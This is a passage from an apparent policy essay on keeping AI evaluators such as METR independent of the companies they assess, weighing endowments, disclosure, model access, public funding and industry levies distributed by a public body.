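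An endowment makes even a bad organisation hard to close, so donors might prefer the ten-year version. It would not satisfy METR's rule, and some people would distrust an evaluator that Anthropic's staff had endowed, even if it could speak freely. Still, for groups willing to take the money, one large gift is safer than the same amount in yearly instalments.

Disclosure takes the least effort of any safeguard and is the easiest to combine with others. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists individual donations, including free access to OpenAI's products worth an estimated $120,000. METR promises to disclose any remaining conflicts in its assessments of companies. Its staff helped write a standard on independence, access and transparency in outside evaluations, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Funders can disclose conflicts too. Open Philanthropy published a summary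 of its conflict-of-interest policy for staff, which covered grant decisions, gifts and personal investments.

Disclosure doesn't remove the bias, though. Researchers could compare the industry-funded drug studies with the others only because they knew who had paid for them, and they still found a gap. Disclosure mainly helps readers decide how much to trust a finding, and it works only if groups trace gifts from donor-advised funds to the people behind them.

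Free access to models matters as much as cash to an evaluator's independence. METR uses a significant amount of free computing on AI companies' systems, and it can't test an unreleased model without the developer's cooperation. A company that disliked a report could end that access without affecting the evaluator's funding. Laws that guarantee access for qualified evaluators would protect their independence more than any limit on donations.

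Public funding does not depend on AI shares. The UK AI Security Institute already supports METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical assistance. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive research group, told Gamboa that AI companies "can't be responsible for their own regulation" and that governments should do their own research on AI's benefits and harms. Government funding brings its own pressures, since a ministry that wants AI investment may not welcome a critical report, and a new government can cut the budget. But these pressures differ from those that come with money from Anthropic's donors, so even modest public funding is a useful counterweight.

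Company money can also pay for independent checks if someone outside the company controls it. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many assessors are small and easily become dependent on the companies whose products they evaluate. If AI companies had to pay a levy that a public body distributed among evaluators, the arrangement would be close to the system that worked in Gujarat. The Alignment Project already does something similar for research on a small scale. OpenAI contributes money, and the UK AI Security Institute picks the projects. Anthropic could do the same voluntarily by giving part of its Public Benefit Fund to an outside body with a fixed budget and the power to choose and regularly change the company's reviewers.
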